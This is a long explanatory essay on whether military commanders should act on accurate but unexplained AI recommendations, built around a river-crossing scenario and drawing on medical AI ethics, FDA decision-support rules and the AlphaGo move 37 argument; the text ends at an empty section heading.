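# Accuracy versus explainability: when to follow a military AI recommendation that comes without reasons

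## What an unexplained recommendation is, and why a commander might refuse it

Armed forces increasingly plan with decision-support systems, software that recommends plans, targets or assessments to a person who decides. A U.S. Army corps using one such system, the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Many of these systems use machine-learning models whose makers can measure how often the answers are right but cannot trace how the model reached a particular answer. A recommendation from such a model may be good even though it comes without reasons. Whether a commander should act on it then depends on how much weight a good record of accuracy deserves by itself.

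Suppose a brigade commander has to get several thousand soldiers and their armoured vehicles across a defended river. The staff have compared two crossing sites. At the road site, a highway runs down to firm, gently sloping banks. The other site, a bend some kilometres downstream, has a fast current, a steep and muddy far bank, and a single track leading to the water. The staff chose the road site and ruled out the bend. The brigade's decision-support system, using the same maps and reports, recommends the bend. The system's crossing plans have done better than the staff's in exercises, but it shows only a ranking and a score, with no reasons.

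Army doctrine can support either site. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90.12* (2008), a manual on crossing rivers and other gaps, calls for currents below 1.5 metres per second, banks that vehicles can climb and approaches hidden from the enemy, and the road site does better on most of these counts. But the manual also warns that the enemy usually knows the best technical sites and defends them heavily. A force that crosses first at a worse site has a better chance of surprise, and can then move along the far side and take the good sites from the flank or rear. The system may have chosen the bend for this reason, or because of an old map or exercise software in which tanks climb mud too easily, and the commander cannot tell which from a ranking and a score.

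A wrong choice can get hundreds of soldiers killed. At least 400 Russian soldiers died in May 2022 in a failed attempt to cross the Siversky Donets in eastern Ukraine, according to Military Times' *US troops practice water crossings after Russia's bloody failures* (2023). The defenders destroyed four pontoon bridges with artillery and with mines floated downstream.

### Who recommends, who decides and who answers

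The staff in a headquarters gather information, work out what it means for each course of action (one possible plan for carrying out the mission), and then make a recommendation to the commander. The Center for Army Lessons Learned sets out this sequence in its handbook on military decision-making. Software can now do part of this work. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for the staff to consider. The system in the crossing story likewise gives advice, alongside the engineers and the intelligence officers.

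The commander decides. Under the American manual, the division assigns each leading brigade a stretch of river for a crossing, and the brigade commander selects the final sites within it.

The commander also answers for the result. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". They may delegate some of their authority to subordinates and staff and hold them responsible for how they use it, but they keep the overall responsibility. This arrangement suits human advisers better than models. An engineer who misjudges a riverbank can explain the error and can lose the job over it. Nobody can hold software to account in this way, so when its advice fails, a commander who might have shared the blame with a negligent adviser bears all of it within the headquarters.

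Criminal law also imposes a narrower liability, called superior responsibility, on commanders who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A crossing that fails through bad judgement is not a crime, so the commander who ordered it would more likely face a board of inquiry or dismissal than a court.

Some of the responsibility lies with the state. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that the state has to judge whether a system is lawful before issuing it. Commanders may then assume that it is lawful within the limits that the state's documents set for its use. That assumption covers the decision to switch the system on, but it does not help a commander choose between the bend and the road site.

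### Why the system gives no reasons

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but its users, and often its makers, cannot understand how it gets from one to the other. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, lists three sources of this opacity in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) and expects military systems to have all three.

One reason a recommendation may come without an explanation is deliberate concealment. Armies classify how their targeting software works, and rightly, since an enemy who knew could exploit it. Another reason is lack of technical knowledge. Sullivan has the general public in mind here, but a brigade staff trained in tactics and bridging is not much better prepared to understand a description of a neural network. In principle, the army can remedy these two problems by giving a few officers security clearance and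 technical training.

The remaining problem is a mismatch between how the model works and how people think. An artificial neural network adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit its training data, and a single output may result from millions of arithmetical operations on those settings. No line of code contains a rule about muddy banks. Even a cleared and well-trained officer could not feasibly follow the whole calculation, and Sullivan argues that doing so would not help much, because the steps do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a consideration for or against the recommendation.

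The army could avoid the problem by buying a model that people can understand, but many researchers believe that more accurate models tend to be less explainable, a belief known as the performance-explainability trade-off. Sullivan reports this belief without committing to it, and allows that black boxes may turn out to be no better than the alternatives. The commander's difficulty is only real if the opaque system outperforms every explainable one available. Otherwise, the army should have chosen an explainable system.

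A recommendation can come with several paragraphs of reasoning and still be unexplained. In the crossing story the commander got only a score, which would rarely happen with a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. Anyone could ask such a system why it preferred the bend and get a fluent paragraph about surprise and enemy dispositions, but that paragraph would be one more output of the same black box. Emelia Probasco and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that language models can mislead their users by fabricating justifications and by making people readier to accept bad recommendations. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes that even models designed to be explainable can be as opaque in practice as models that offer no explanation.

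### What "explain it" can ask for

A commander who tells the staff to "explain it" could want any of three things, and the staff may be able to provide one without the others.

The commander may be asking for a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the model turned its inputs into this output. For the crossing, the developers might show that the bend's high score came mostly from the model's processing of drone images of the far bank, and that without those images the road site would have ranked first. Engineers need this kind of account to find faults. It could also save the brigade if it showed that the score depended on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the map. But the commander still would not know from it whether the far bank is undefended.

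The commander needs the recommendation's evidential basis, meaning the facts on which it rests, with their sources and dates. For the river crossing, these might be that a drone found the gun positions above the bend empty at four this morning, that intercepted radio traffic placed the enemy's reserve opposite the road site last night, and that engineers measured the current at the bend four days ago, before the rain. The staff can follow up on each of these facts. For example, they can send the drone back, or measure the current again using a floating object, a known length of riverbank and a watch.

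*AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical system that supplies some of this information. As a target prepares to move, an analyst asks for options using only the aircraft and weapons already on the scene. The new recommendation comes with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and with a revised estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and the legal adviser can then weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

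With an opaque model, nobody can be sure that the listed facts produced the recommendation, but those facts can still be reasons to follow it. If the guns above the bend really are gone, that is a reason to cross there, whatever happened inside the software. An invented fact is far more dangerous than an incomplete account of the mechanism, and the staff can catch an invented fact by checking it.

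People often treat the two requests as one. Nicholas Carroll, writing in 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, suggests that a system that labels a vehicle hostile with 95 percent confidence should also indicate which features contributed, such as movement patterns, radio emissions and recent location history. This list explains part of the mechanism, because it identifies the inputs that counted, and it also points towards the evidence. But if the entry is only "radio emissions", without a time or a source, nobody can use it to check whether the emissions came from that vehicle or whether they came today.

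Validated reliability is a measured success rate on a stated task under stated conditions. For the crossing, a test report would show how many exercise crossings the system planned, on what rivers and against what opposing forces, and how often its chosen site and the staff's worked. The report would give the commander a reason to trust the system, much as a surgeon's results give a patient a reason to trust the surgeon, but it would not explain the choice of this particular bend. Boothby asks whether test results can ever be a sufficient basis for "explaining" an outcome, since a model may reach right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

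Every success rate also has a validated range, meaning the tasks and conditions for which it was measured. A recent American experiment illustrates how narrow that range can be. In DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the U.S. Air Force gave planning problems to AI tools and to American, Canadian and British personnel. The best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs met that standard. These figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

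Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, openly explained what lay behind this impressive gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately picked unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under time pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and reworked the written briefings so that its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, an earlier round in the same series, the algorithms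 wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would have worked.

The 97 percent figure can still be correct, but it applies to one tool, tested on carefully prepared data against planners working outside their specialities. It also counts any plan that would work, whether or not it was the best available. The organisers entered weather effects by hand because their simulation could not fully include them. A brigade commander looking at a river after four days of rain could learn very little from the figure. The system in the crossing story has a more relevant record because it comes from crossings, but how widely that record applies would still depend on the rivers and opponents in those exercises.

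### Why the trouble starts with disagreement

If the system had recommended the road site, the commander would have crossed there for the staff's reasons and could have used them to defend the order afterwards. The model's opacity would have done no harm, except perhaps by giving the staff false comfort if they took the agreement as grounds to skip a last patrol. But the system recommended the bend, and its record is the only argument for crossing there, while every reason anyone can state favors the road site.

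A system's better record can help only when the commander and the system disagree. A commander overrides the system by rejecting its recommendation and acting on their own judgement. Doing this at every disagreement leads to the same orders as having no system. But a commander who always follows the system has handed over the decision and will still be blamed for the result. Carroll describes how people under pressure over-rely on a machine that seems authoritative, a tendency known as automation bias, but also reject useful advice from one that is opaque or sometimes wrong.

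An officer who approves recommendations faster than anyone could examine them has formed no view of their own, and so never finds out which ones they would have disagreed with after a careful look. The approvals may look like agreement, but the officer is relying only on the system's track record.

The argument for reliance, which the philosopher Alex John London has made for medicine, is that people may justifiably follow a system they do not understand when sound tests show it to be more accurate than they are. The objection from command responsibility is that commanders must be able to justify each order to their superiors, their troops and the public, and the system's success rate, though grounds for confidence in the system, is not enough to justify an order. The objection from legal accountability is that the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how war may be fought, requires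 judgements about each attack, and Sullivan argues that a commander cannot properly make them without knowing what the recommendation is based on. The objection from adversarial novelty is that an enemy who adapts or tries to deceive creates situations that testing did not cover, and Probasco and colleagues warn that systems of this kind are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

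## The medical argument for relying on validated black boxes

London argued in 2019 that medical AI should not generally have to justify its advice, because medicine is mostly not a field where experts understand the causes at work. The opposing view is that a machine should explain its recommendations because a doctor expects a specialist to say why a treatment is right. London accepts this view in fields where experts do understand the causes. A commander who wants to use London's argument needs to know which of its steps also apply to military decisions.

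### Bridges, aspirin and mastectomy

An engineer who designs a bridge knows which properties of the ground, materials and traffic decide whether it will stand. The engineer can quantify them and calculate, within a small margin of error, how the bridge will behave under load, and can therefore explain to a town council why the piers have to be so thick. London values such explanations because they let people judge the decision, hold the expert to account for avoidable errors and see that nobody is imposing an arbitrary preference on them. But engineers can give them only because they know nearly all the causes that matter.

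Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although why it helps remains uncertain. Drug researchers start from theories about disease, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use. Half of those that reach large final trials fail in them.

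Some medical theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could have explained this reasoning clearly to any patient, but it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

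Doctors' own judgement is also partly opaque. Patients often differ from the people in the trials in age, ethnicity or other illnesses, and doctors adjust for this from experience, sometimes without being able to say which facts decided the matter or whether an equally good colleague would agree. Researchers can at least run software on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes. Less accurate advice means missed diagnoses and needless procedures, so London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without firm evidence of some compensating benefit, is a "lethal prejudice". London accepts that other benefits could outweigh accuracy, and limits the claim to fields where causes are poorly understood.

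A river crossing raises both kinds of question. Whether the far bank at the bend will hold a tank is an engineering question, and a commander can reasonably insist on an explanation, or simply on a soil test. Predicting where the enemy will have its guns tomorrow is closer to medicine. The staff's reasons for such a prediction are theories, and until someone tallies the results of crossings, they may be no better founded than the surgeons' theory was.

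### The pneumonia model

A much-cited case challenges London's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The ranking still matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive.

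Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital treats ordinary patients on the general ward, where 10 in every 100 die, and asthmatics in intensive care, where 5 in every 100 die. Without intensive care, 20 in every 100 asthmatics would die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that asthmatics have the lower risk with current care. If the hospital then uses the model's scores to decide who can do without intensive care, it will turn away the asthmatics, and 15 more in every 100 of them will die.

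Caruana and colleagues concluded that doctors must be able to read the model. They preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

London replies that the network estimated who dies under the usual treatment, whereas the doctors wanted to know who would die without special treatment. The network's estimate can help find patients whom the usual care is failing, but neither it nor a readable model trained on the same records can identify who needs intensive care. Correcting the weight for asthma fixes only the error that the doctors happened to recognise, and any other group that gets unusually prompt care will distort the scores in the same way. London wants the hospital to decide first what decision the model is for, then collect data that bear on it (here, who received which treatment) and test the model on that decision alone. Being able to read a model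 can even encourage misuse. One hospital model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission, and a doctor can see that link in the model without knowing what to do about it.

London is right about what went wrong. Explaining the network's inner workings would not have turned its forecast of deaths under treatment into a forecast of deaths without it. But Caruana and colleagues better explain how the error could have been found. An ordinary accuracy test uses more records from the same hospitals, where asthmatics also went to intensive care, so the network would have passed. A trial in which doctors acted on the scores would have exposed the error, but patients would have died. Someone who could see that asthma lowered the score would have spotted the problem quickly. Nothing in London's argument counts against such a quick inspection where a model allows it.

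The system that recommends the bend could have gone wrong in the same way. If the units that crossed at difficult sites in the exercises also got most of the smoke, artillery and engineers, difficult sites would have a good record and the model would learn to favour them. A commander who crossed at the bend with ordinary support would then face more danger than the model predicted, as asthmatics would if a hospital turned them away.

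### What London means by validation

London takes the safeguards largely from drug regulation. Regulators approve a drug for named conditions, and London wants each system to have designated uses too, with regulators discouraging likely uses that nobody has tested. Developers should test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Researchers should then compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure results that matter to those patients, such as survival. Audits should continue after a hospital adopts the system, because patients and treatments change.

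By these standards the crossing system is still at an early stage. An exercise record resembles a test on stored data more than a prospective trial, because umpires or simulation software decide which crossings succeed.

Several critics doubt that software can be tested the way drugs are. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Conditions can also change while an algorithm is in use. Their example is a model that learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still overestimates the danger, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Overtreatment is hard to spot, because a patient who survives an unnecessary operation looks like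 a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. London asks for trials as well as audits, but the example shows that a single trial, done before the factory closed, would not protect these patients.

Models can also perform poorly in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote a critic who argues that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. One model outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training, but many of the photographs taken in a poorly lit Thai hospital were unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can guard against this by comparing their patients with those in the training data. To do so, doctors need to know how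 the developers built and tested the model, but not why it gave a particular answer.

### Computational reliabilism

A program's good success rate gives a doctor grounds to expect that its next answer will be right. Whether it also gives the doctor a justified belief about this patient, as opposed to a good bet, is less obvious. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that it does. Their position, computational reliabilism, applies an older philosophical view of knowledge to software. On that view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. A person can believe a good thermometer's reading without knowing why the liquid rises. Likewise, doctors can believe the chemotherapy dose a program calculates if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time.

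Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot do this job by themselves. Suppose a second program explains the first by showing that the size, shape and colour of a mole led to a diagnosis of melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe this explanation is faithful, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a serious problem for explanations added to a black box from outside, but less of one for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

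Everything then depends on how people can tell that a program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or comes from the way the developers built the model
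- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, regroups the indicators under technical performance, grounding in scientific knowledge, and the debate and testing through which a community accepts or rejects a program. He also argues that accuracy alone does not make a program reliable. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means guesswork. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still holds that nobody is entitled to believe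 its classifications, because what makes someone a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which have no known connection to the distance between a person's eyes.

London would accept a well-tested result without a theory, so the two defenders of black boxes disagree here. London's safeguards would also keep the face classifier out of use, because sorting stored photographs is not a prospective trial of any decision. But Durán's requirement usefully raises the question of whether the inputs could plausibly carry information about the answer. A commander can ask this about the bend without knowing how the model weighed its inputs. Drone images and intercepted radio traffic plainly bear on where to cross.

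A system may also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, although Durán notes reports that IBM's claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This does not prove the software was wrong, because the doctors may have been mistaken.

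*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that we cannot yet settle such disagreements by following whichever side is more reliable, as computational reliabilism seems to suggest, because which side is more reliable can depend on how broadly one defines the task. A system might do better than doctors across all patients with a disease but worse among those over eighty who also have kidney failure. Similarly, the crossing system might do better than the staff across all the exercise rivers but worse on muddy ones after rain.

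### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting, so a program's reliability alone is not enough reason for a doctor to follow its recommendation. They describe a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can fully believe the program's result and still disagree about which risk to take.

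Véliz and colleagues agree that this gap between belief and action exists, and add that software can hide it. A program that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement if the program is a black box. Unlike soldiers ordered to cross a river, the patient can at least refuse.

The same goes for a ranking of crossing sites. The bend's score combines a forecast of what will happen there with a rate of exchange between casualties, hours and lost equipment. The developers chose that rate, or the model learned it from how umpires scored the exercises. A commander might trust the forecast and still reject the recommendation, for instance because the brigade must save its bridging equipment for a second river. With only a ranking and a score, the commander cannot separate the forecast from the rate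 of exchange.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) say in *Response to our reviewers* that doctors must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the procedure in question and must understand the input data and its quality, though they need not become programmers. Doctors should also watch for a decline in their own skills. These requirements come close to asking for the evidence behind a recommendation, so even the philosophers who defend black boxes would not be content with only a score for the bend.

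### Whether accuracy has to be traded away

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) borrow London's phrase to suggest that preferring accurate black boxes to readable systems can be a lethal prejudice too. An accurate recommendation helps patients only if a doctor acts on it, and experts often reject software they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors working alone are right 80 percent of the time. A black box is right 95 percent of the time, but they follow it in only half of their cases, chosen at random. A readable system is right 90 percent of the time, and they always follow it. The doctors would then be right 87.5 percent of the time with the black box and 90 percent with the readable system.

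This is a good reply to anyone who treats a laboratory accuracy figure as a benefit to patients. It is weaker against London's argument, because a prospective trial that measures patient survival already tests the doctors and the software together. If more patients survive with the readable system, London's reasoning favours it. Hatherley and colleagues object to giving accuracy priority in every case, but like London, they do not want to ban black boxes.

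Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, calls the performance-explainability trade-off a myth. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report, she argues that readable models can perform about as well as deep networks when the data are structured and contain naturally meaningful features, as medical data often do. Readable models can even be more accurate, because people who understand a model's results can process the data better the next time. Rudin and Joanna Radin also point to image-recognition systems that developers made more readable without much loss of accuracy. Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions until someone shows that no readable model can match them.

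Rudin and Radin cite Caruana's pneumonia work as evidence that readable models can match black boxes in accuracy, while London cites it as an example of researchers giving up accuracy. Both may be right if the loss was small. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, note that it has sometimes been difficult to get transparent models to match black boxes on complex tasks. Whether a readable model can be as accurate probably depends on the task. Rudin's case is weaker for a brigade's system, which works from drone video, intercepted conversations and written reports, all much less tidy than a table of blood results. The army could still follow Rudin's rule by trying to build a readable system before it issues an opaque one, and sharing the comparison with the commanders who will use the system.

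Another option is to keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be partly wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that an approximation can still help doctors predict how the output would change if the inputs changed, and give them some evidence to justify a decision. Experiments with clinicians have had mixed results. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports one in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

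Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They also found that many arguments for explainability assume that the software decides alone or that the doctor consults nothing else. An opaque recommendation is less troubling if the doctor also examines the patient, just as choosing the bend is less reckless if the commander also sends a patrol.

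### How American regulators treat a hidden basis

The US Food and Drug Administration has had to turn part of this dispute into rules. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of the exemption, which is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

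- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

Two of the agency's examples illustrate the last condition. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies for the exemption because it shows the doctor the full studies, the strength of each, the basis of the ranking and which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but the FDA treats it as a device because it does not supply the full studies or identify the closest matches.

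A large training set does not make up for a recommendation whose basis the doctor cannot see. The agency describes a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

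The FDA mostly wants doctors to see a recommendation's evidential basis and the software's validated reliability. It asks for the inputs, the studies behind the software, the validation results and a note of any missing patient data. It accepts machine learning and does not expect doctors to trace a network's calculations, though the key variables in the mammogram example provide a little mechanistic explanation.

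Failing the test keeps a program under the agency's oversight rather than banning it. For many devices, that oversight includes review before sale, so a regulator may have to check a product whose recommendations doctors cannot check themselves. But software that analyses medical images remains a device, and so under the agency's oversight, however well its makers explain it.

The FDA also considers the review condition unmet when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the software's recommendation. This is one reason a sepsis alarm counts as a device. A commander who receives forty pages of supporting evidence ten minutes before the first boats leave has much the same problem.

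The FDA issued the current text on 29 January 2026, replacing its 6 January version. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January update allows more products onto the market without prior review. For example, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. But the update kept the condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation and, according to the National Law Review, added language on weighing time pressure and the level of automation.

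### The conditions behind the argument

London's argument works best for tasks like reading scans in a large hospital, which are fairly stable, so last year's success rate is a reasonable guide to this year's. When the lighting, the patients or the software change, someone has to measure it again. Past success is a weaker guide for a brigade crossing rivers, because the task differs at each river and may change between the reconnaissance and the crossing.

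A hospital also sees many similar cases. If a system is right in 1,600 of 2,000 cases, its true success rate on cases of that kind very probably lies between 78 and 82 percent. If a military system succeeds in 16 of 20 exercise crossings, its measured rate is also 80 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. Few armies will ever have 2,000 comparable crossings, except in simulation.

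It is also harder for an army than for a doctor to find out who was right. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, and a randomised trial can show how similar patients fare under a different treatment. After a crossing at the bend with heavy losses, nobody can observe what would have happened at the road site, and no army will assign real brigades to crossing sites at random.

The people involved must also agree on what they want. They usually do when the task is to detect a cancer, but they may not when the decision is whether to stop treating a dying patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that black boxes may suit such decisions poorly, because disputes often arise when families cannot tell whether doctors think treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. Greater accuracy does not resolve that question, or the question of how many casualties a six-hour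 lead is worth to a commander.

Finally, the argument assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but they do not deliberately mislead a hospital's software. An enemy who learns what the brigade's system looks for can move the guns away from the bend, let the drone photograph the empty positions, and bring the guns back after dark.

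## A commander offered a plan like AlphaGo's move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19 and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move that good players normally avoid there. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000. One commentator called it unthinkable. Fan Hui, a professional who was judging the match, first thought the move was bad but later saw that it made all the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one.

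The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, asks what a commander should do with a plan like move 37. London argues that doctors may rely on a well-tested system they do not understand. Simpson goes further, arguing that commanders can have a duty to follow one, and that they would not deserve the blame if the plan failed.

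### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson calls the quality of move 37 "unpredictable brilliance". The move was brilliant because it helped decide the game, and unpredictable because the experts watching would not have played it, and probably would still have refused if a computer had recommended it. Simpson expects decision-support systems to produce plans like this occasionally, and thinks much of the systems' military value will come from them. A plan that no trained officer would have chosen can unbalance an enemy who has prepared for what trained officers do, while a system that only confirms or slightly improves the staff's plan gives an army little advantage.

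Software can find such plans partly because it can practise so much. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned only by playing 4.9 million games against itself, and it beat the original by 100 games to none. Software also lacks human fear. In a series of simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 and strongly favoured flying straight at its opponent and firing head-on. Human pilots avoid that shot because it risks a collision, and their instructors forbid it in training. Simpson adds that success in the simulator may not carry over to real air combat.

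In Simpson's main military example, the system recommends sending a main battle tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Officers learn to avoid this because enemy soldiers can hide in buildings and attack a tank from close range. Simpson attributes a significant share of Russia's losses in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to misplaced armour. But the system may have calculated that there are almost certainly no enemy infantry in the streets. The enemy may still be digging in on the far side of the town to block a vital bridge, and a tank could get there and drive them out before they finish. The commander may be given none of this reasoning and see only a recommendation that looks likely to get a tank crew killed.

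### Who carries the extra risk

A surprising plan usually endangers different soldiers than the ordinary plan would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary plan has 100 infantry soldiers lead the attack through the town, with four tanks behind them. Each infantry soldier has a 4 percent chance of being killed, and each of the 16 people in the tanks has a 1 percent chance, so about four people die on average. If the surprising plan has the tanks lead instead, each infantry soldier's risk falls to 1 percent and the average falls below three deaths, but each tank crew member's risk rises tenfold, to 10 percent.

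Commanders make such trades all the time, and Simpson thinks they can be justified by fewer losses overall or a better chance of success. But the soldiers affected may never learn that anyone made the trade, and with an opaque system the commander may not know how large the trade is. If the system is wrong about the empty streets, the crews take the extra risk for no benefit.

### Who takes the blame

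Simpson builds the case about blame from a simpler one involving the Phalanx, an automatic gun that some warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. In this case, a future version must hit 1,000 drones in five seconds, and it fires only while its operator holds down a button. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. If one shot hits the wrong thing, blaming the operator would be exploitative, because it would let the armed forces avoid blame for a system they chose.

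A commander given a surprising plan may have hours to think, but Simpson argues that the time does not help much. The plan contradicts the principles officers use to judge plans, so the commander can judge it only by the system's general reliability. The people who tested the system, bought it and approved it for operations are responsible for establishing that reliability. If the commander uses the system as they directed and the plan fails, they bear most of the responsibility. Simpson extends this argument to unsurprising recommendations, and accepts that commanders would lose their claim to praise along with the blame. Sometimes nobody would deserve blame, because the institution had properly weighed the risk of such failures against the system's expected benefits.

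This claim is about moral blame and does not change Army policy or the law on superior responsibility. But Simpson is right that an institution should not issue a system, train its officers to rely on it and then treat a bad result as the error of one officer alone.

The commander keeps more of the responsibility than Simpson suggests. The commander must first confirm that the system suits the situation, and Simpson thinks little remains to do after that. Yet Simpson also says that a training record isn't enough to determine how far to trust a system in war, because real enemies differ from training opponents and keep adapting. The brigade's intelligence officers might know what the enemy did last night, which the testing office cannot, so the commander still has to decide whether the record applies, and that is a large part of the decision.

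Moving the blame also changes which choice is safer for a commander's career. At present, a commander who overrides the system and loses can cite accepted military principles, while one who follows it into a disaster has little defense. Under Simpson's scheme, following the system becomes the safe choice, so an officer with good reasons to doubt a recommendation has an incentive not to voice them.

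### Why patients may refuse and commanders may not

Simpson considers an objection from several bioethicists, who worry that diagnostic software, even when it gets better results than doctors, may weaken patients' trust in their doctors and exclude patients from decisions about their own treatment. Simpson agrees that these are real drawbacks. A patient who wants to know the basis of a diagnosis may turn down an unexplained one and accept a worse chance of recovery, because the patient bears the risk.

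Soldiers in a professional army consent to danger when they join, but after that they have to obey orders, and nobody asks for their consent again before an attack. Simpson argues that, in return, their commanders must expose them only to the risks the campaign requires. A commander who rejects a better plan because nobody can explain it gives up other people's safety for the sake of an explanation. So if a plan will achieve the objective at less risk to soldiers and civilians, and "this is known within their military", commanders have a duty to follow it.

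This is a strong argument against a commander who simply feels uneasy about software. But it depends on the word "known", and Simpson writes elsewhere in the chapter that nobody can know in advance whether a particular surprising plan is better than the staff's. A note adds that nobody can know afterwards either, because only one of the plans gets carried out. The duty can still make sense if the army knows that the system's plans turn out better on average than the staff's. To know that, the army needs some way of scoring plans.

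### What "accurate" means for a plan

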